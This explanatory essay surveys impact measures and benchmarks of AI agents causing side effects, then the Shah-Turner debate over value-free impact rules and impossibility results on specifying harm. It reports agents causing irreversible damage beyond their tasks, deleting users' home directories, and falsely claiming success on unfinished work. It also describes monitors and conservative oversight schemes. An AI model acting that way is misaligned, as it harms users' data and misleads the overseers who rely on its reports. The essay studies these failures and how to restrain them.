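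Many of these failures are unfinished tasks, but Lia and Roy Dipta also counted collateral damage, which they define as an irreversible effect outside the scope of the task. It occurred in 1.5% of runs on the original tasks and 20.0% of runs with all the complications. The request to change another app raised the rate most by itself, to 25.2%. The 1.5% figure is probably a better estimate than VeriHarm-Bench's 58% of how often agents cause damage when the instruction is clear and nothing interferes, because these tasks weren't chosen for having led an agent to cause damage.

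Agents handled unclear errors badly. If a booking tool fails after buying a ticket, an agent that tries again without checking may buy a second one. When the unclear error was the only complication, agents mishandled it in about half of runs, and the action took effect twice in 41% of the mishandled runs. In other cases, the app refused the repeated action or repeating it changed nothing.

The user may not find out about an agent's side effects. Agents reported success on an unfinished task, or claimed to have done something they hadn't, in 61.4% of runs with all the complications present, compared with 27.4% of runs on the original tasks. A safeguard that relies on the user's reports, as Kosoy's protocol does, would miss damage that the agent had hidden by claiming success.

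### What OpenAI measures and how it tries to prevent damage

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a test of accidental data loss. The evaluators put a user's changes and data in the agent's way and check whether the agent overwrites them. Higher scores are better, and the last column counts only runs where the agent also completed the task correctly.

| Model | Avoided overwriting data | Avoided it and completed the task |
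|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

OpenAI added cautious instructions to the prompt for earlier models. It trained the three GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting data without needing those instructions, so that they could work more independently. Sol, the largest, matched GPT-5.5 on the combined score but was slightly worse at avoiding overwrites.

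A second safeguard is to ask the user before acting. OpenAI gives its models a policy that lists which actions need confirmation, and developers can adapt it to their own products. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 on confirming financial transactions, 0.99 on high-stakes messages and 0.93 on other actions. These scores are much better than those for avoiding overwrites, perhaps because a payment is easier to recognize than a command that will destroy somebody's work.

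OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The users had given the model full access to their computers without a sandbox, which would have limited what it could reach. While trying to change the setting that stores the home directory's location, the model deleted the directory itself. OpenAI called this an honest mistake, directed users towards safer permission settings and added more safeguards.

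This is the kind of failure Turner expected, and an impact penalty based on the same faulty prediction would not have stopped it. A sandbox would have limited the damage. The agent that emptied file2.txt, by contrast, did so on purpose to meet the user's requirement, so a penalty for changing other files could have prevented this.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorized transactions or deleting data. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also monitors the model whenever it uses tools. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the monitoring system checks for behaviour such as destructive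 changes that nobody requested and can pause or stop the agent.

A good result on one safety test does little to predict how a model will do on another. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four benchmarks covering misuse, hidden malicious instructions and misaligned goals. They found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models similarly. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

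### How the tests recognise damage

Some of these tests compare two states of the world, as impact measures do, but all of them require someone to specify what counts as damage.

| Test | What counts as damage | What the test compares |
|---|---|---|
| VeriHarm-Bench | One outcome per task, chosen by a model | The final files with that outcome |
| FavorBench | Failed tests of other teams' services | The code with and without the favour |
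| EffectWorld | Breaking one of three rules, or changing anything outside the goal | The state before and after a replay of the agent's actions |
| BackDrop | Failure types that the researchers defined | The final databases and the log of actions with what the task allowed |
| OpenAI's overwrite test | Loss of the user's planted data | The planted data with what remains |

VeriHarm-Bench comes closest to using a list of harms, although models wrote the list. Its tests miss any damage they don't specify, and any that the agent reverses before it finishes. Chen and colleagues describe two other benchmarks from 2026. UnderSpecBench uses checks written by hand, while SABER looks for violations in the changes an agent makes to its workspace.

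FavorBench's method is the most like a counterfactual baseline. After an absent team's service fails its tests, FavorBench undoes only the favour and reruns them. If the service now works, the favour caused the harm. But the tests had already specified what the service was supposed to do.

EffectWorld's check for changes outside the goal is broader, covering any record the agent should have left alone. The check relies on a precise statement of each task's intended result, which users usually don't provide when they ask an agent to do something like tidy a folder.

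### Have researchers tried impact measures on these agents?

No published experiment appears to have used relative reachability or AUP in its original form on a language-model agent. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that existing impact measures work only in fairly simple environments, such as gridworlds. These measures require a full view of the world's state, which an agent working on the open internet doesn't have.

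The number of states is also a problem for relative reachability, which averages over every possible state. A file of only 1,000 bytes has more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible contents.

Even with unlimited computing power, the formula would understate the harm of deleting an irreplaceable file. It measures how quickly the best possible policy could restore a state, and some sequence of keystrokes would reproduce any file exactly. Without discounting, the deletion would therefore carry no penalty. With discounting, the penalty would depend on how long the retyping took, so it would be very small for a short file containing the only copy of a password. In practice nobody could restore that file, because nobody would know what to type. A useful version of the measure would have to account for the information the agent has as well as the actions it can take.

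The closest attempt is *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, which keeps the form of AUP's penalty but uses scores from a group of overseers. These can be smaller language models or simple automatic checks. Each overseer scores the proposed action and a cautious default, such as handing the decision to a person. The penalty adds up the differences between each overseer's two scores, and λ sets its weight.

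After each action, the method adds η(ℓ − α) to λ, where ℓ is the loss from that action (between 0 and 1), α is the rate of harm the designer will accept and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 5% and η is 1, an action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.95 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.05, so it takes 19 harmless actions to cancel out one harmful one. If λ rises far enough, the agent always chooses the default. If the default is safe, the average loss eventually falls to α or below, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces.

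The method worked in two tests. On a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, weak overseers restrained a stronger agent that the researchers had given harmful aims. In MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based games that track unethical actions, the method substantially reduced violations while the agent kept its reward. In both tests, the rate of harm was close to the target.

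This lets designers set λ without guessing, but someone has to notice each harmful outcome and report it as a loss. The method limits the average rate of harm over time, not the damage from any single action. Unless λ starts high, the agent could delete a home directory before anyone has reported a loss.

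## Can one rule be value-free, safe and useful?

Every test of language-model agents depended on somebody to specify the damage. Rohin Shah, whose 2019 method infers preferences from the state of a room, had argued a year earlier that impact measures face a similar limit. He claimed that no measure can meet all three of these requirements:

- *Objectivity*: the measure does not depend on human values.
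- *Safety*: it prevents every catastrophic plan.
- *Usefulness*: an AI that follows it can still do useful things.

Shah believed this but wrote, "I certainly haven't proven this claim," and added that his argument wasn't strong enough that everyone should mostly believe it. In a March 2019 newsletter, quoted that year in the online discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, he made the milder claim that the three requirements are hard to satisfy together. He expected that making a rule objective and safe would make it much less useful.

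### Two islands and a lake

Shah argued mostly from examples, but the reasoning behind them can be shown with two imaginary islands that have the same land, buildings and machines. On each, an AI could drain the lake. People on East Island hold the lake sacred and would regard its loss as the worst thing that could happen. People on West Island want the land for farming and have no use for an AI that isn't allowed to drain the lake. A value-free rule works from the same description of both islands, so it must either allow the draining on both or forbid it on both.

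| | East Island | West Island |
|---|---|---|
| The rule permits draining | Disaster | The AI does the job |
| The rule forbids draining | The lake survives | The AI is useless for the job |

A rule that is safe on East Island is useless on West Island, and the only difference between the islands is what people want.

The islands can't match in every physical detail, because what people want presumably depends on their brains. A rule based on brains or behaviour could distinguish the islands, but it would no longer be value-free. The argument also depends on the AI having no other way to provide farmland. If it could clear a hillside instead, West Island would lose little from a ban on draining the lake.

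The assumption that one rule has to serve both islands is more questionable. A designer only needs to protect the people who exist, and can choose a rule that suits them. For example, a fixed limit on how hard a robot may push requires no model of anyone's values while the robot is running, even though the designer chose the limit because people don't want to be injured. The design of this rule depends on human values, but the rule would still work if the AI had learned the wrong ones, which is the main thing people want from a value-free rule.

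### Go and the elder-care robot

One of Shah's examples was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. If people had valued human superiority at games highly enough, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. Shah asked how an impact measure could allow AlphaGo in our world but forbid it in a world like that without knowing something about values.

Alex Turner replied that people could still beat a low-impact Go program later, even if only by switching it off. Its victory would be catastrophic only for someone who wanted humans never to lose, and he thought human goals were not like that. He distinguished catastrophes from harmless events by whether they destroy people's ability to pursue many different goals.

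Another participant suggested a more realistic goal of this kind, never to cause extreme suffering, even in a computer simulation. Turner accepted that impact measures do nothing about suffering inside an AI's own computations, but he considered that a separate problem.

Shah's other, more ordinary example was an AI asked to design a robot to care for elderly people. He weakly claimed that AUP, Turner's penalty on changes in an agent's abilities, would not let the AI do this. If it did, he expected it would also permit a catastrophic plan for some other goal. One of his reasons was that the robot's design might help people work out how to build a dangerous AI. A harmless design and a disastrous one can be files of the same size, and the difference lies in what people later do with them.

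Turner answered that AUP takes some account of what people want, because people may switch off an agent whose actions they dislike. Being switched off would change the agent's abilities, so the penalty discourages actions that make this more or less likely. Shah replied that his claim might then not apply to AUP, but only because AUP would no longer be objective. He added that an AUP agent still couldn't stop an asteroid, even if everyone wanted it to. Turner maintained that the method doesn't require learning values. The designer doesn't have to supply a model of values, but the agent's behaviour would still depend on how it expects people to react.

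### The bucket of water

In Stuart Armstrong's similar example of a bucket of water, the physical change stays the same and only its importance varies. A robot taking the fastest route across a shallow pool knocks the bucket into it, which slightly changes the balance of salts in the pool water.

| What people care about | Can the robot undo the change? |
|---|---|
| Having a bucketful of water | Yes, by refilling the bucket from the pool |
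| The exact balance of salts, for an industrial process | Only with a lot of difficult work |
| This particular water, from a dead husband's last bath | No |

Turner pointed out that an AUP agent would walk round the bucket. Armstrong replied that this doesn't work as a general policy. Nearly every action does irreparable damage according to some conceivable utility function, so an agent that avoided all such damage would do nothing. He argued that only human preferences determine whether kicking the bucket is forbidden, acceptable or necessary in a given case.

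Two readers tried to distinguish a bucket worth protecting from an ordinary one without using preferences. One suggested that AUP would penalize the robot more for spilling an expensive mixture, because the spill would set back many goals that need the mixture by roughly the cost of remaking it. The other imagined that somebody will later pour the water into a nuclear reactor, which explodes if the salts are wrong. A rule against predictably redirecting large amounts of energy would protect that bucket and ignore an ordinary one.

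Both suggestions help with the industrial water, but neither protects the bath water. The bath water is cheap to replace with similar water, and the robot wouldn't cause an explosion by spilling it. Its loss matters only because of what the water means to one person.

Krakovna thought a designer could supply the missing information in two ways. If the robot is crossing the pool to put out a fire, the designer can lower the weight on the whole penalty. If the water is precious, the designer can give more weight to the states or goals that involve it. She did not think an impact measure had to be value-free, as long as it needed less information than learning human values in general. Armstrong agreed, and thought a measure needs some human preferences but not all of them, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact.

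### Turner's list of requirements

The exchange between Shah and Turner began in 2018, when Turner published requirements for impact measures meant to restrain arbitrarily powerful agents. A measure had to be value-free, give roughly the same answer however the agent represents the world, and work in any environment a computer could simulate. Turner imagined a definition of impact that humans would share with aliens, or even with intelligent patterns in the Game of Life.

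He left values out for the usual two reasons: a safeguard shouldn't rely on value learning that may fail, and a measure that could distinguish good changes from bad ones would make the safeguard unnecessary. The second reason applies only to measures that need a full account of human values, so it doesn't rule out one that needs only the information that somebody treasures the bath water.

Turner also objected that people declare things impossible too easily. He had worked on AUP alone for two months and thought he had overcome several problems that had seemed impossible. He warned that it is hard to tell "it really can't be done" from "I don't presently see how to do it". Shah conceded that he had put the claim too strongly, but he still wanted anyone designing a new measure to explain why the general argument didn't apply to it. That is a reasonable demand even if the argument is not a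 proof.

Turner later added a notice to the list withdrawing his support for this way of grading impact measures. He directed readers to his later essays, which begin with people's ability to get what they want. He also conjectures in them that AIs with the wrong goals tend to cause catastrophes because they seek power. If the conjecture is right, he thought it 85% likely that AUP's basic idea, pursuing a goal without gaining power, would prevent catastrophe.

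AUP was still supposed to protect people without information about what they want, so this was not a concession to Shah. But while preparing the essays, Turner suggested a three-way trade-off of his own, with low confidence. A measure might be able to combine only two of the following: large effects, no prescribed way of describing the world, and few or no assumptions about values. He thought AUP might achieve small good effects without a prescribed way of describing the world or information about values.

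### How much value information is enough?

Krakovna said on AXRP that she doubted a measure could be both value-free and useful, largely agreeing with Shah. She had explained in the 2019 discussion that random goals in the real world would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules, so a penalty based on them would mostly measure things nobody cares about. An agent that couldn't perceive air molecules would avoid this problem, but it might also fail to notice poisonous gas in a room, so somebody has to decide which invisible details matter.

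Krakovna did not think this was a serious problem. She thought the important question was whether designing a measure is easier than learning human values in general. She mentioned Shah's method, which infers preferences from the state of a room without questions or ratings. Another possibility was to use a broad sample of things people care about as the auxiliary goals, in the hope that protecting them also protects the rest.

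In the same discussion, Daniel Filan doubted that this would save much work. Even the heat from a computer eventually changes the weather, which affects when people meet and which children they have. To ignore such changes, a measure would need a description of the world close to the one people use to judge it. Filan suspected that a designer with such a description could just teach the AI human values and leave out the measure, although he called this more of an impression than a belief.

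Krakovna later gave a reason on the AXRP podcast to keep a separate impact measure anyway. People may find it easier to understand what the AI has learned if one part of the reward function specifies low impact. A separate measure might also keep working when the task reward is wrong, if its information comes from another source, such as the state of a room.

The measure may also need information that is easier to provide than a value judgment. One contributor to the discussion suggested asking people how different two situations are, instead of which is better. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an agent whose reward covers only some attributes of the world, and its results support avoiding impact when a reward is incomplete. A designer who follows this advice doesn't have to say how much each omitted attribute is worth. But the agent still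 needs to know which attributes to leave unchanged, or it will again count trivial changes, such as the movement of air molecules, as impact.

### Can anyone specify harm completely?

Shah's claim concerns rules that ignore values. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, makes a broader claim, that nobody can completely specify harm for an AI even with better algorithms or more data. The theorem is

*I*(*O*; *I*) < *H*(*O*)

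Here *O* is the truth about what is harmful, and the *I* inside the brackets is the AI's specification. The entropy *H*(*O*) measures, in bits, how uncertain someone would be about the truth without the specification. The mutual information *I*(*O*; *I*) is the part of that uncertainty that the specification removes. The theorem therefore means that some uncertainty always remains.

The result assumes that harm is external, meaning that something outside the specification determines what is harmful. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) also requires *H*(*O*) to be greater than zero, and attributes the result to externality and the data processing inequality. Under this inequality, processing evidence cannot add information about its source.

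But the data processing inequality shows only that a specification can't contain more than all the information about harm, so it could still contain all of it. Suppose that whether an action is harmful depends on one toss of a fair coin, and the specification records the result. The coin is outside the specification, yet the specification contains the toss's full one bit of entropy.

To exclude this case, "external" has to mean that the specification always leaves something about harm unsettled. The theorem is then true, but it restates its assumption. The assumption may still be right, and Young points out that people have not fully specified harm even in medicine after thousands of years of trying. But that is evidence about human concepts, and the mathematics adds little to it.

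The theorem also doesn't apply to partial constraints. Suppose an agent is equally likely to consider any of 100 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The entropy of the harmful/harmless label is then about 0.47 bits per action. The last column shows *I*(*O*; *I*)/*H*(*O*), which Young proposes as a measure of how well an AI is aligned.

| Actions the rule forbids | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions allowed | Bits about harm | Ratio |
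|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50, including all the harmful ones | 0 | 50 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 20, including all the harmful ones | 0 | 80 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| 9 of the harmful ones | 1 | 90 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| Exactly the 10 harmful ones | 0 | 90 | 0.47 | 1 |

The theorem excludes only the last row. The rules in the first three rows are incomplete but prevent all harm. The ratio is a poor guide to safety, because it is higher for the rule that allows one harmful action than for any of these three. If that action destroys a city, the rule with a ratio of 0.23 is much better.

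The safe rules that allow more useful actions also contain more information about harm, which is the trade-off Shah expected. A value-free rule can contain some of this information if harmful actions tend to share a physical feature, such as being irreversible. Impact measures depend on this correlation. It may hold for most damage in a kitchen, but the example of the two islands shows that it can't hold for every set of values.

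Young recommends partial constraints too, namely hardware that limits a robot's speed, force and reach regardless of its software. Young compares this hardware to a circuit breaker, which trips whenever the current is too high. Young also acknowledges that physical harms may be easier to specify than others. A force limit could prevent a broken rib, but it wouldn't stop a robot from reading a diary or a coding agent from deleting a file.

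Other impossibility results concern checking an AI's behaviour. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), no general procedure can decide, for every sufficiently expressive system, whether it is about to cause harm. This rules out a monitor that is always right, but not one that blocks every action it can't prove harmless. Such a monitor would also block some useful actions.

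### Strict rules, narrow tasks and shared needs

A rule can easily be value-free and safe if it doesn't have to be useful. Shah illustrated this with a task worth at most 1 point, where doing nothing is worth 0. If the designer subtracts 2 points for anything except doing nothing, the agent never acts. By his count, this penalty met every requirement on Turner's list except the one that the measure should rest on a natural concept. So he thought the list should also require that the AI can do things. Even this rule is safe only where doing nothing is safe, and it isn't safe for an AI that has just taken over a moving car to do nothing.

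A single rule can more easily be value-free, safe and useful when the task is narrow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an incomplete specification isn't necessarily unsafe, because the danger depends on the task, the environment and the available actions. For example, a robot arm bolted to a kitchen counter can't trample the neighbour's flowers, so its specification doesn't need to mention them.

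The theorem by Marklund and colleagues about how much information a safe objective needs also allows for easy cases. Their minimum number of bits is

(1/*p*) · KL

where *p* is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. The KL term is larger when results chosen without regard to people's wishes fall further short of the safety threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and such results score about 0.01, the KL term is about 2.3 bits.

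If the agent can always bring about some particular outcome, *p* is 1 and the minimum is 2.3 bits. If even the most attainable outcome is possible only once in a million cases, the minimum is 2.3 million bits, because the objective needs so many fallbacks. The formula removes Marklund and colleagues' reason for thinking that a narrow task needs an enormous number of bits, but it gives only a lower limit, so it doesn't prove that a few bits are enough.

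The two-islands argument is also weaker for needs that nearly everyone shares. It requires one group to need a change that would be a disaster for another, and no group needs the air to become unbreathable. A rule against removing oxygen would therefore protect both islands without blocking anything either needs. This rule contains information about people, since a value-free measure would treat oxygen like any other gas, but the designer can get that information from a biology textbook.

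Restricting the rule to shared needs lowers the standard of safety from preventing harm to preventing catastrophe. In the 2019 discussion, Wei Dai argued that this would limit what people could use the AI for. An AI that is safe only in this sense might still cause serious harm short of catastrophe. That might be acceptable if the AI were reducing the risk of human extinction, but not if it were inventing a better widget or helping someone get ahead at work.

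Some catastrophes may also lack a clear moment when a shared need is violated. One participant in the 2018 discussion described a world in which AI makes everything change faster and people need more AI to keep up, until they can no longer steer events. No single AI would have to do anything more drastic than what people asked for. Turner replied that limiting the impact of each AI would at least slow this process. But the limit would slow helpful changes too, unless somebody told the AI which ones people wanted.
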